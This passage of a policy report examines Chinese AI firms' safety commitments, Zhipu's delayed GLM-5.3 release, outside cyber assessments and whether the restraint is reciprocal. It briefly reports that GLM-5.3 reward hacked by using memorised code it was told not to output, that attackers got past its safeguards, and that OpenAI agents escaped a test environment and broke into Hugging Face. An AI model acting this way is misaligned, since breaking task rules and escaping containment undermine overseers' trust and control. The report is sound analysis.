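Accounts differ on how much Zhipu restricted during the two weeks. Axios reported that only selected security partners would get access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. KrASIA, a business news site, described a narrower restriction, with partners and verified users getting the most sensitive cyber functions first. DeepLearning.AI's article, written before the weights were released, lists prices for using the model through Zhipu's subscriptions and paid online service. If ordinary customers could already buy access, Zhipu had delayed only the release of the weights.

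There is a sound reason to treat Zhipu's own service differently from downloaded copies of its model. Zhipu told reporters that it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. On its own service, Zhipu can run those systems and shut out customers who misuse the model. It can do neither for a downloaded copy, as Zhipu acknowledged, according to Axios.

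Zhipu released the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, before those of the full model. Flash has 320 billion parameters and the full model has 753 billion. Users had already been trying Flash under the name Ox Alpha without knowing who had made it. DeepLearning.AI's article mentions no safety delay for Flash. It may have been so much less capable at cyber tasks that it needed none, but Zhipu's reasoning would be easier to follow if the company had published the capability level at which it delays a release.

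Zhipu released the full model's weights on the evening of 28 August. The licence allows commercial use and further training. 凤凰网 reported that it requires a security review only from organisations with annual turnover above US$10 billion that want to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. This condition might affect a large cloud provider, but it would not stop criminals or hostile governments, the main worry with a model of this kind, because they would ignore the licence.

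#### Concordia AI's view of the delay

A researcher at Concordia AI said they knew of no Chinese lab that had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay an open-weight release (ChinaTechNews, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). The researcher took the delay as a sign that Chinese companies were becoming more sophisticated about the risks of open weights.

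The claim is probably right, because Concordia AI follows Chinese developers closely and a public delay is hard to miss. It is also modest, since the researcher's wording allows that other companies may have quietly delayed models for the same reason. Zhipu's practice had clearly improved since GLM-5.2 two months earlier. This time it warned the public about a dangerous capability, published cyber scores that included those where it trailed American models, and gave security specialists a head start.

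The length of the delay is less impressive. Zhipu announced a two-week delay on 14 August and released the weights exactly two weeks later. Setting the date in advance makes the delay look more like a waiting period than a test the model could fail, although the model could also have passed a real test on time.

Anthropic took longer over a comparable decision. In April 2026 it limited Claude Mythos Preview, its first model able to build sophisticated attacks on its own, to trusted defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. DeepLearning.AI's article describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's restrictions on their most capable cyber models as permanent, since organisations must register to use the models, and Zhipu's as temporary. Closed developers lose fairly little money by restricting access because registered customers still pay them. Zhipu could have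 kept the weights private for longer, but it would have given up some of the appeal of an open model.

### Outside assessments of the two models

CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, three weeks after the release. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and that its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February. CAISI also reproduced two of Zhipu's scores in science and mathematics, which is a reason to take the company's other figures fairly seriously. It was less convinced by Zhipu's coding claims. On a private test that the model could not have seen in training, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6.

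CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), published on 29 September, quoted that result and found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks without human help.

Two further assessments appeared at the end of October. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as capable of developing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated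 its way to correct answers* (2026).

CAISI called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards mixed. Anthropic found that simulated attackers could usually get past GLM-5.3's safeguards, and Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of the tasks it was given.

#### How far to trust Anthropic

Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so a finding that a cheap Chinese rival is unsafe helps Anthropic sell its own models. It also reported that the same attempts failed against Claude, a comparison that favors its own product. Anthropic also stood to gain from the timing. According to Axios, the Trump administration appeared in August to be considering ways to regulate open models, and strict rules on open weights would hurt Zhipu much more than Anthropic.

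Even so, the finding is probably right in substance. Irregular used the officially released weights and reached a compatible result with different tests. CAISI had already found gaps in the previous model's safeguards, although it belongs to a government that regards Zhipu as a security concern. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests, so Anthropic would have risked embarrassment by exaggerating. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledged that the model's abilities could help defenders, which they had no commercial reason to stress.

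Zhipu made the same point about defenders more forcefully when it presented the release as an "open shield" for an open world. It has some evidence for this. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models because the safeguards on American models made them refuse to help. A model that refuses very little is useful to people who need to understand an attack quickly, but it is just as useful to the people carrying one out.

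It is harder to say how much harm the release could do. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, warned three days after the launch that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He too speaks for a competitor. DeepLearning.AI's article suggests that the danger may be overstated, because American and British testers found that Kimi K3, another leading Chinese open model, never achieved the most serious kind of attack in 41 attempts at different flaws. But in Zhipu's tests Kimi K3 scored 32% on that benchmark and GLM-5.3 scored 54%, so we can't assume that the reassuring result for Kimi K3 applies to GLM-5.3.

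#### Following instructions

Irregular also looked at whether GLM-5.3 obeyed the rules of a task. In one set of tests, the researchers told the model not to output memorised code. The model repeatedly output it anyway and used it to reach the right answers. Irregular interpreted this as reward hacking, in which a model gets the expected result by breaking a rule that the task was meant to enforce.

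According to DeepLearning.AI's article, Zhipu knew about the general problem and had tried to prevent reward hacking during training. The violations were minor in themselves, but a model that ignores restrictions is more worrying when it is also good at breaking into computers. The download page for GLM-5.3 has no results on whether the model ignores restrictions, although Zhipu describes there how it kept the model from cheating on several benchmarks.

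### The release compared with the Seoul promises

The table compares the GLM-5.3 release with the Seoul commitments. "Cannot be judged" means the public evidence is consistent with the company having either kept the commitment or ignored it.

| Seoul promise | Verdict | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | Met | Partners tested the model before launch, and Zhipu evaluated it for two more weeks before releasing the weights |
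| Assess risks before and during training, "as appropriate" | Cannot be judged | Zhipu noticed that cyber capability was growing faster than expected, but its checks during training are not public |
| Set thresholds and explain them | Failed | No published thresholds |
| Explain how safeguards will keep risks below the thresholds | Failed | Zhipu described its safeguards in general terms, without linking them to a threshold |
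| Set out what happens if a model reaches a threshold | Failed | No published procedure |
| Not develop or deploy a model if its risks stay above the thresholds | Cannot be judged | Without a threshold, nobody outside can tell whether the model crossed one |
| Keep improving the ability to do all this | Cannot be judged | More caution than with GLM-5.2, but no information on spending or staff |
| Assign responsibility and resources | Cannot be judged | No public account of who approved the release |
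| Be open about how the company carries out its promises | Failed | No framework and no published results from the two-week evaluation |
| Share further details with trusted bodies, such as the home government | Cannot be judged | Any such exchange would be private |
| Explain how outsiders help to assess risks | Met in outline | The partners' names are public, but their instructions and safety findings are not |
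| Red-team for severe threats, internally and externally | Met for cyberattacks | No public results for biological weapons or loss of control |
| Protect unreleased weights | Cannot be judged | No public account of security during the two weeks |
| Reward outsiders who report problems | Cannot be judged | Zhipu offers to scan other people's code, which is a different service |
| Report capabilities, limits and suitable uses | Met for capabilities | The download page has detailed scores but no section on limits or unsuitable uses |

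The remaining Seoul practices, such as research on the effects of AI on society, concern a company's work in general, so a single release provides little evidence of whether the company follows them.

Zhipu failed all four rows because it had not published a framework with thresholds, an explanation of its safeguards and a procedure for dangerous models. With such a framework, it could have passed them without changing how it released GLM-5.3. Zhipu had evidently done some of the thinking that a framework requires, since someone at the company decided that GLM-5.3 was dangerous enough to delay and, two weeks later, safe enough to release. Zhipu could easily have published the reasons for both decisions, and outsiders could then have judged whether it would make the same decisions again.

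The promise to stop matters most for restraint, and the GLM-5.3 release doesn't show whether Zhipu would keep it. If Zhipu had set a threshold at the ability to attack widely used software without human help, and had promised to release such a model only if its safeguards would still work after download, GLM-5.3 would probably have failed that test. Releasing the weights would then have broken the promise. If the threshold had instead been an attack that could shut down a country's power grid, GLM-5.3 might have passed comfortably, and Zhipu could have released it with the same weak safeguards and kept its word.

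The outside assessments show that Zhipu released a model with a dangerous capability that it had identified itself, and with safeguards that gave little protection. They do not show that it broke the promise to stop, because the Seoul text would have allowed either threshold. Many people would still consider the release careless. Others would point out that stronger American models already existed, that defenders had been using one of them since April to fix the worst flaws, and that an open model lets smaller organisations do the same.

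A published framework would not have guaranteed a better outcome. A few weeks before GLM-5.3's launch, OpenAI agents being evaluated on ExploitGym escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI is a Seoul signatory whose framework sets a threshold for cyber capabilities, and it scored highest of all the companies on the White House pledge. Its framework did at least give outsiders a standard for judging the failure.

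## Whether Chinese companies kept their December 2024 commitments

The December 2024 commitments are harder to check than the Seoul ones because they set no deadlines and don't require any particular document. The companies promised to red-team each model before releasing or updating it, to disclose their safety measures, and to tell the public about their models' limits and risks. A company can test a model without making any record of it public, so most of the evidence concerns what the companies published.

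### The July 2025 disclosures

Concordia AI reports that CAICT gave signatories until 15 March 2025, less than three months after they signed, to explain how they were carrying out the pledge. CAICT asked how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used to evaluate safety. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as references.

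The answers appeared that July on a website for the pledge. According to CAICT, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices, including safety team structures, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. CAICT had also asked for evaluation datasets, but its summary doesn't mention them.

CAICT's report doesn't name the 18 companies that made disclosures. It counted 22 signatories by January 2026, five more than at the start. If only signatories made disclosures, at least 13 of the original 17, or just over three-quarters, published something within seven months, even if all five newcomers did too. For comparison, about seven in ten of the non-Chinese Seoul signatories had published a safety framework by the end of 2025.

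However, the Chinese companies had an easier task. A Seoul framework must set thresholds and specify what happens when a model reaches one, while a "practice" could be a short account of who runs the safety team. The 18 companies disclosed an average of 2.4 practices each, although the pledge has six points. CAICT calls the 43 practices "typical", so it may have left some out, but a company that had documented its work on every point would presumably have had more listed.

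CAICT's report also describes work by several signatories, without saying whether the examples came from the disclosures. China Mobile issued internal guidelines on AI security risks. iFlytek audits its training platform's code and runs penetration tests on the platform, as the pledge's infrastructure point calls for. Tencent built a tool that scans 30 kinds of AI software components for known flaws, and Ant Group added filters to its financial assistant. These are real safety measures, though any large technology company would have commercial reasons to take them.

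The same report contains much less about Chinese work on severe risks. To show how a company should set red lines, CAICT uses the example of Alibaba, which has rules on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property, but its example for frontier risks is OpenAI. Its examples of testing for deceptive behaviour come from Anthropic, OpenAI and foreign research groups such as Apollo Research. CAICT had the companies' disclosures, including their risk baselines, when it wrote this. If a signatory had disclosed a threshold for biological weapons or cyberattacks, a report promoting Chinese industry practice would probably have mentioned it, though CAICT may have preferred well-known examples.

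Nobody outside the companies is known to have checked the disclosures. CAICT lists testing as a step the industry could take in future to confirm that the disclosures are true and the measures work. CAICT is also poorly placed to be a strict auditor, since it drafted the pledge, recruited the signatories and thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile for helping with the report. The disclosures are good evidence that most signatories answered when CAICT asked, but weaker evidence of what the companies do before they release a model.

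### Whether DeepSeek missed a "second round"

In October 2025, AI Frontiers reported that some key companies, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments", meaning the 2025 commitments framework. If DeepSeek had signed in 2024 and declined to sign again seven months later, after becoming China's best-known AI developer, that would suggest it was backing away from the pledge.

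A reader commented under the article that this was highly misleading. The reader said that the "second round" was only a plan for future work, which no company had yet signed, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original pledge.

The launch announcement supports the commenter's main point. According to the text CnAISDA presented, the network's own members launched the framework, and Concordia AI's list of founding members includes no companies. The announcement doesn't list any company as a signatory of the new text or mention a signing. It says CAICT will work with "签署企业" (the companies that have signed) to implement the framework through disclosure and testing. CAICT apparently treated the existing signatories as covered by the revised text without asking them to sign it.

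The commenter was less accurate in calling the framework a work plan, because it is a full seven-point pledge, which its sponsors call a code of conduct. *Frontier Safety Policies* also reports that five more companies signed the revised version. If that is right, there was a second round of sorts, but only new companies signed. Alibaba, Tencent and the other original signatories would then have been absent from it, just as DeepSeek was.

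On either account, DeepSeek's absence reveals almost nothing about its attitude to the pledge. DeepSeek probably took part in the July disclosures, since at least 13 of the 17 original signatories seem to have done so, but this is unconfirmed because CAICT's report doesn't name it among the participants.

### Published safety results

The broadest evidence on transparency comes from SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, looking for published safety results that it could match to a specific model. The developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report on the study, gives the totals.

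| Finding | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety result matched to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases presumably came with some safety information but no result for the specific model released. Thorbecke wrote that a safety report accompanied 3.6% of the releases. That is slightly too generous, because 22 of the 31 results appeared only after launch. The delay matters most for open weights, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

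These figures don't directly measure compliance with the pledge. Many of the releases came before the companies made it in December 2024. The published totals also combine the years, so they can't show whether disclosure improved after the signing.

These figures limit how much the rate of publishing safety results can have improved since the pledge. If only 300 of the 857 releases came after the pledge, and all 31 published results belonged to those 300, the rate after signing would be about 10%, or 3% counting only results published at or before launch. Both assumptions favour the companies, since Chinese developers have released models much faster in recent years and some of the results may be older than the pledge. Publishing safety results was therefore still unusual after the companies signed.

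SemiAnalysis also counted every release equally. A developer that tested its flagship model, published the results and then released nine smaller versions without separate results would score one out of ten. This score is a poor measure of danger, because a small model for phones can do much less harm than a flagship. But it more fairly reflects whether the developer kept its pledge, since the commitment to test AI models before release has no exception for small ones.

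The companies did not promise to publish their test results, so a company could keep the pledge by testing thoroughly in private and describing the risks plainly. The 813 releases with no safety disclosure are therefore more troubling than the low number of published results. Companies behind these releases might still have kept the pledge, because it lets them describe risks in a service agreement, where a researcher looking for safety evaluations might not count them.

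The totals also combine signatories with non-signatories. Seven of the nine developers signed the pledge, but Moonshot and StepFun did not. If signing made a difference, the seven should have started publishing more after December 2024 while the other two continued as before. There are only 31 results across nine companies and almost six years, so a breakdown would have to show a large difference to be convincing. The study also leaves out the other ten original signatories, including Huawei, iFlytek and 01.AI.

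A fair comparison requires the same count for American companies. The leading American developers usually publish a system card with a flagship model, but Google, Meta and Microsoft have also released many small models. Counting every model equally would probably lower the American rate a lot. It would be surprising if the rate at launch fell as low as 1%, but the size of the gap is unknown without a count.

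### Tests that outsiders can't see

Despite the missing publications, signatories almost certainly ran some tests on their public chatbots before launch, because Chinese law already required testing. The pledge would have made more difference to models outside the approval process, but tests of those models are the hardest for outsiders to see.

CAICT could fill part of the gap with its own tests. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), from the scholar Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, reports that CAICT invited Chinese companies to register their models for assessment in June and July. CAICT would then issue certificates and publish the results. This goes beyond the pledge, which doesn't mention outside testers. But companies choose whether to register, and a certificate issued in the summer can't show that a company tested the model it released in November.

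The content of CAICT's tests has also varied. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding recalls comparing three Chinese safety benchmarks and finding that only CAICT's received regular updates. He also noticed that the updates had become narrower. The first version, from April 2024, tested whether models showed a desire for power or hostility to humanity. The May 2025 update, five months after the companies signed, reported only on hallucinations, in which a model presents false information as fact.

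Hallucination is a serious problem. CAICT reports rates above 10% for language models and above 30% for models that also handle images or other media. Testing for it also fits the pledge, whose testing clause stresses reliability in fields such as medicine and law. But a foreign government couldn't learn from an update limited to hallucinations whether the companies had tested for the abilities that worry it most. CAICT has since widened the benchmark again to cover frontier risks.

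The government has also started a benchmark. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, described a state-led project in July 2026 to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. A common benchmark would make the signatories' testing easier to compare if the results named each company. CAICT's published hallucination rates are averages for models as a group, so customers and regulators abroad cannot use them to check whether a particular company kept its commitments.

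### New safety measures in autumn 2026

The SemiAnalysis count stopped in mid-September 2026, just before several large developers began to do more. Tencent, a signatory, did the most publicly. When it launched its Hy4 language model on 4 November, it said it would release the weights and system cards "in the coming days" (Tencent 2026). Thorbecke writes that the system card is 81 pages long and includes independent evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.

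This is a large improvement on usual Chinese practice, and it goes beyond the pledge, which doesn't require outside testers or published results. Tencent launched the model before publishing the card, so Hy4 would fail SemiAnalysis's stricter test of having results available by launch. That matters less if the card came out no later than the weights, because until the weights were released Tencent could still have corrected a problem on its own service.

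Tencent also restricted the model's cybersecurity training data to reduce the risk of misuse in cyberattacks and harmful biological research, according to Chang (2026) in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*. Restricting data suits an open model better than training it to refuse, because users can remove a refusal fairly easily, but to add knowledge the model never acquired, they have to find suitable data and train it further.

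The restriction means Tencent gives up part of the market among security companies, which want models that can find flaws. Zhipu had made this ability a selling point of GLM-5.3 less than three months earlier. Giving up some of that market is better evidence of restraint than a signature or a long document. How much Tencent gave up depends on how far Hy4's cyber skills fell, and a model can still learn some of those skills from ordinary programming data.

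Thorbecke reports that DeepSeek, another signatory, commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. This is close to the research on "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents that DeepSeek promised in 2024. Companies commonly pay for their own audits, and such audits can still be honest. The value of DeepSeek's assessment depends on whether the assessor had enough access and freedom to report bad news, and on whether DeepSeek was willing to delay the model if the assessor found that it could escape control. Thorbecke doesn't name the assessor or give the result.

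Alibaba's conduct is the hardest to interpret. Thorbecke reports that it introduced new guardrails for its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed. Keeping the weights private reduces the risk of misuse, but it also lets Alibaba charge for its best model and stops competitors from offering the same model more cheaply, so a company that cared only about revenue might do the same. Alibaba could separate the two motives by stating which abilities the model must lack, or which safeguards must work, before it would release the weights.

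Thorbecke describes DeepSeek's and Alibaba's steps in a sentence each, in an opinion column, so her account deserves less weight than Tencent's published card. She calls herself a sceptic and thinks the recent trend is probably not enough. Even so, three of the most important signatories did more in a few weeks than their 2024 promises required, after the industry had published very little for almost two years.

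### Moonshot and the effect of signing

Moonshot signed neither the December 2024 commitments nor the Seoul ones, but it made a similar change at about the same time. Thorbecke reports that it reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. When Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about new models, covered the model on 23 October, Moonshot was offering it through its paid online service and had promised to release the full weights by 4 November.

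The previous model, Kimi K3, gives an idea of what Moonshot had to reduce. Moonshot released it on 16 July. The British and American government testers published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later, four days before the weights were due. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

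Moonshot apparently chose to give up some capability, even though it could have argued that its model trailed the American ones and needed no special caution. It also had less capability to lose than Zhipu or a leading American developer, because Kimi K3 was not especially strong in this area. Running the same tests on Kimi K3.1 Pro would show how large the reduction was. A fall from step 17 to step 15 could be chance, but a fall to step 5 would mean that Moonshot had given up a substantial amount of capability.

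| Company | December 2024 commitments | Reported step in autumn 2026 | Required by the pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Signed | System card with outside tests | Only the disclosure of limits and risks |
| Tencent | Signed | Less cybersecurity training data | No |
| DeepSeek | Signed | Outside assessment of loss of control | No |
| Alibaba | Signed | New guardrails, stronger model kept closed | No |
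| Moonshot | Not signed | Reduced cyber capabilities | Had made no promise |

Moonshot acted without having signed, which weakens the case that the signatures caused Tencent, DeepSeek and Alibaba to act. All four companies faced the same pressures that autumn: foreign governments were testing Chinese models, GLM-5.3 had made the danger of open weights a public issue, and Chinese officials were preparing new rules. These recent pressures fit the timing of the changes much better than a pledge from December 2024 does.

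The SemiAnalysis study may have added to the pressure after Reuters reported it on 9 October, but it can explain only part of what followed. Tencent could have written a system card in the four weeks before Hy4's launch, but it must have decided which data to leave out before it finished training the model.

Signatories also promised to study frontier safety and publish the results. Concordia AI's newsletter from early 2025 describes a paper from Alibaba's research academy, which found that a debate between two strong models can help a weaker model learn to supervise them. The paper appeared in January 2025, within weeks of the signing, so Alibaba kept its promise with work it had almost certainly begun earlier. Two months later, researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Xiaohongshu, a social media company that was not one of the 17 signatories, also published a paper on a closely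 related problem.

Comparing the signatories with a single non-signatory can't prove that the pledge had no effect. The signatories include most of Moonshot's main competitors, and a company may adopt its competitors' standards without signing anything. The pledge could also have helped inside the companies that signed, for instance by giving a safety team a reason to ask for more staff, but that would take time to affect a release. StepFun would be a useful second comparison because it also signed neither pledge and SemiAnalysis included it in the count.

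The clearest effect of signing was the disclosure exercise of July 2025, when CAICT asked the signatories to describe their safety work. Eighteen companies provided accounts that they probably would not have published otherwise. Moonshot had not signed, so CAICT had no pledge to cite when dealing with it.

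## Whether the pattern of conduct is reciprocal

A Chinese developer's restraint is reciprocal only if it responds to comparable restraint by someone else and depends on that restraint continuing. *Reciprocity in International Relations* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010) describes the usual pattern as responding in kind to another's actions. The Chinese pledges would meet this standard only if they came after comparable Western ones, depended on them and required the signatories to give something up, and if the signatories' conduct changed when the other side's did.

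### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

The political scientist Robert Keohane distinguished two forms of reciprocity in 1986. In specific reciprocity, particular parties exchange things of roughly equal value, and each can see whether the other has delivered. In diffuse reciprocity, a party follows a norm that a wider group shares. It expects the group as a whole to treat it well in return, but doesn't track what any one member owes it.

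*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US and Chinese governments reached a consensus on more favourable tariff treatment for US$30 billion of goods in each direction. This is a good example of specific reciprocity, because each government can count the goods and would presumably withdraw its concession if the other did. Diffuse reciprocity is more like letting another driver out of a side road. Nobody expects that driver to return the favour, but the habit would probably die out if most drivers stopped doing it.

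The pledges can't be specific reciprocity. No Western company or government was a party to the December 2024 commitments, and the Chinese text doesn't name any foreign promise that the companies were reciprocating. The exchange would also have been unequal, because the Chinese companies that signed only at home didn't promise to stop at a threshold, as the Seoul signatories had.

The signatures could be a case of diffuse reciprocity. AI Frontiers describes Chinese safety work as an "organic diffusion of best practices", and mentions that Shanghai AI Laboratory ran its risk tests with Inspect, evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute. Chinese and foreign developers share some ideas about what a responsible company does. But a norm of diffuse reciprocity should also create a sense of obligation, which looks weak so far, since eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had published no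 safety framework by the end of 2025.

It is also hard to tell diffuse reciprocity from imitation. A company that feels bound by a norm should keep to it even when this is inconvenient, and should eventually lose patience if most of the group ignores it, while a company that is only copying others need not do either.

### Order, conditions and cost

The Chinese pledge came after both the White House and Seoul commitments, as it would if it were a response to them. Zhipu's signature fits less well, because Zhipu signed at Seoul on the same day as the Western companies and so could at most have been responding to the White House pledges of 2023. Signing later is also weak evidence of reciprocity, since a company that was merely slow to adopt the idea would have signed later too.

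Neither text sets conditions, but a company might keep a condition private, because "we will be careful if you are" makes a poor public statement about safety. Anthropic, an American signatory, came closest to stating one publicly. When it dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it cited the difficulty of acting alone, so its restraint did depend on what its competitors did, including those outside China.

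Thorbecke quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese signatory Zhipu, as saying that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, will require international cooperation to keep the whole world safe. Tang did not say what Zhipu would give up if that cooperation came about, or what it would do if it didn't.

Chinese developers gave up little by signing the commitments. They gave up more in some later acts, including Zhipu's two-week delay in releasing the GLM-5.3 weights and Tencent's and Moonshot's limits on their models' cyber skills. A simple calculation shows how much this difference matters.

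### How far a signature should change an estimate

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a given developer is a reciprocator, meaning it would match another company's restraint. Reciprocators sign safety pledges with probability 0.9, and other developers sign with probability 0.7 because signing requires little of them and helps their reputation.

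Out of 100 such developers, 40 are reciprocators and 36 of them sign. Of the other 60, 42 sign. A signatory is therefore one of 78 companies, of which 36 are reciprocators:

(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.36 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 46%

The signature has raised the estimate from 40% to about 46%, which would hardly justify a change of policy.

Now suppose that the developer holds back the weights of a profitable model. Reciprocators do this with probability 0.5 and others with probability 0.2. Twenty reciprocators and 12 others hold back, so a developer that does so has a 20 in 32 chance, or about 62%, of being a reciprocator. Holding back weights is rarer than signing, but it is better evidence because reciprocators are 2.5 times as likely as others to do it and only about 1.3 times as likely to sign.

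With the same numbers, a refusal to sign would be more informative than a signature. Four reciprocators and 18 others refuse, so the estimated probability that a company is a reciprocator falls to 18% if it refuses. This inference holds only if someone asked the company to sign, and it is not known whether anyone asked Moonshot.

The result for withheld weights depends heavily on why other developers might withhold theirs. If a regulator is pressing every developer to be careful, those that would never reciprocate might withhold weights with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2. Withholding then raises the estimate only to about 45%, slightly less than a signature did in the first case. The GLM-5.3 delay is also a milder act than the one in the example. A company with no interest in reciprocating could easily wait two weeks, particularly if it could sell access to the model in the meantime.

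#### From the company to the state

A company's restraint is weaker evidence about its government than about the company itself. If Zhipu delays a model, its shareholders bear the cost and Beijing gives up very little. The company may also have reasons that officials don't share or know about. If Beijing later decided that a model was strategically important, it could probably override the company's caution.

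Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40% chance that Beijing would match American restraint. A company like Zhipu might have a 35% chance of holding back a model if Beijing would match that restraint, and a 30% chance if it would not. If the company does hold one back, the estimated chance that Beijing would match American restraint rises only to about 44%.

The same is true of American companies. A foreign official who watched Anthropic withhold a model would be wrong to conclude that the US government was ready to slow down.

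A government order would be much better evidence than company signatures. If Beijing told every developer to withhold models above a certain level of cyber capability, it would be accepting harm to its own industrial policy, and the order would be informative even if no company had signed a commitment. The December 2024 commitments are somewhat better evidence about the state than Zhipu's Seoul signature is, because MIIT's think tank organised them, but a ministry loses little by organising a pledge.

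### What Chinese companies did when American conduct changed

American conduct has changed several times since the pledges, in both directions. If Chinese restraint were reciprocal, it should have followed.

| Change on the American side | What happened next in China | Fit with reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| January and February 2025: a new administration rescinds the main order on AI and plays down safety in Paris | MiniMax and 01.AI sign the Seoul text, and CAICT collects disclosures and expands the domestic pledge | Poor |
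| February 2026: Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Zhipu delays GLM-5.3 in August, and others take new safety measures in the autumn | Poor |
| April 2026: Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders | Zhipu releases GLM-5.2 without a known delay in June, then delays GLM-5.3 in August | Partial |
| September 2026: three heads of American AI companies call for slower development | The Foreign Ministry criticises the call, while Tencent and Moonshot limit their models' cyber skills | Unclear |

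The first two rows count against strict reciprocity. Chinese companies became slightly more careful even as the US government lost interest in safety and a leading American company withdrew a promise. The evidence from 2025 is weaker than it sounds, because the companies were mostly making promises and describing existing work, which took little effort. Still, a company that was careful only because Americans were would have had a good excuse to stop.

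The third row contains the best evidence of a response. Anthropic restricted a model because of its hacking ability, and four months later Zhipu delayed one for the same reason. But Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in between with no sign of similar caution, so if Anthropic's example prompted the delay, it took a long time to do so.

Zhipu attributed the delay to the model's fast-growing cyber capability, and a company that paid no attention to Anthropic might well have become nervous at the same point. If Anthropic lifted its restrictions on a model of this kind and Zhipu then stopped delaying its own, that would suggest Zhipu was reciprocating rather than responding only to the capability.

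Tencent and Moonshot made their changes within two months of the September call, but some of the work, such as choosing the training data for Tencent's Hy4, probably began earlier.

American conduct is no better evidence of reciprocity. No American company is known to have tightened its own rules because 17 Chinese competitors signed a pledge.

### Other explanations for the same conduct

#### Imitation

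Imitation explains the form of Chinese safety work well. CAICT pointed signatories to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, and Tencent's system card for Hy4 is a type of document that American developers made standard. It is sensible to borrow a method that works, so doing so doesn't imply a bargain with the people who invented it.

Imitation lets American companies influence Chinese ones by example, but it gives them no leverage. An imitator hasn't promised to copy the next practice, and may keep an old one after its inventor drops it.

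#### Customers and investors

Appealing to customers is a good explanation for the parts of the pledge about privacy, reliability and secure infrastructure. Foreign governments may matter as well as businesses. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, wrote that Beijing's message at the July 2026 World AI Conference was aimed at developing countries, and that policymakers in Washington were "not the target audience". A Chinese company selling in those countries benefits from a reputation for safety whatever American companies do. Appealing to customers is a weaker explanation for the cuts in cyber skills, because security companies would have paid for those skills.

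Investors have reasons to favor some precautions and oppose others. In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer pointed out that larger models cost more to train, so Chinese companies are tempted to keep them closed and charge for access. That fits Alibaba's decision not to release the weights of its more powerful model, but not Zhipu's decision to release GLM-5.3's weights after two weeks. It also doesn't explain why a company would publish a system card like Tencent's. Shareholders might value a system card if they feared that a dangerous model could lead to lawsuits or a ban, but they would usually dislike a delay.

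#### Domestic regulators

The influence of Chinese regulators best explains the timing. After Xi's speech of 17 July 2026, Schaefer expected tighter rules and more testing of models' capabilities before release. Samm Sacks, a China specialist who attended the conference, observed that officials there used careful language that companies would interpret and might benefit from following.

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 a month before that speech, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3, with its weak safeguards, the day before. Zhipu's delay came four weeks after the speech. The new safety framework followed in September, and then came Moonshot's weaker model and Tencent's system card. Regulators also have power over companies that signed nothing, which would explain why Moonshot behaved much like the signatories.

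The timing isn't proof, because models were becoming more dangerous over the same months and no company has said that it acted to please officials. Beijing also has its own motive. Thorbecke argues that a government so concerned with control has little incentive to let autonomous machines operate unchecked if they might threaten the party's hold on power. If this is the main reason for the new caution, that caution should last as long as the party feels threatened, and American restraint would have little effect on it.

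#### Fear of American restrictions

Chinese developers also have reason to worry that Washington might restrict open models, their main product abroad. A company could hope to avoid a ban by looking responsible.

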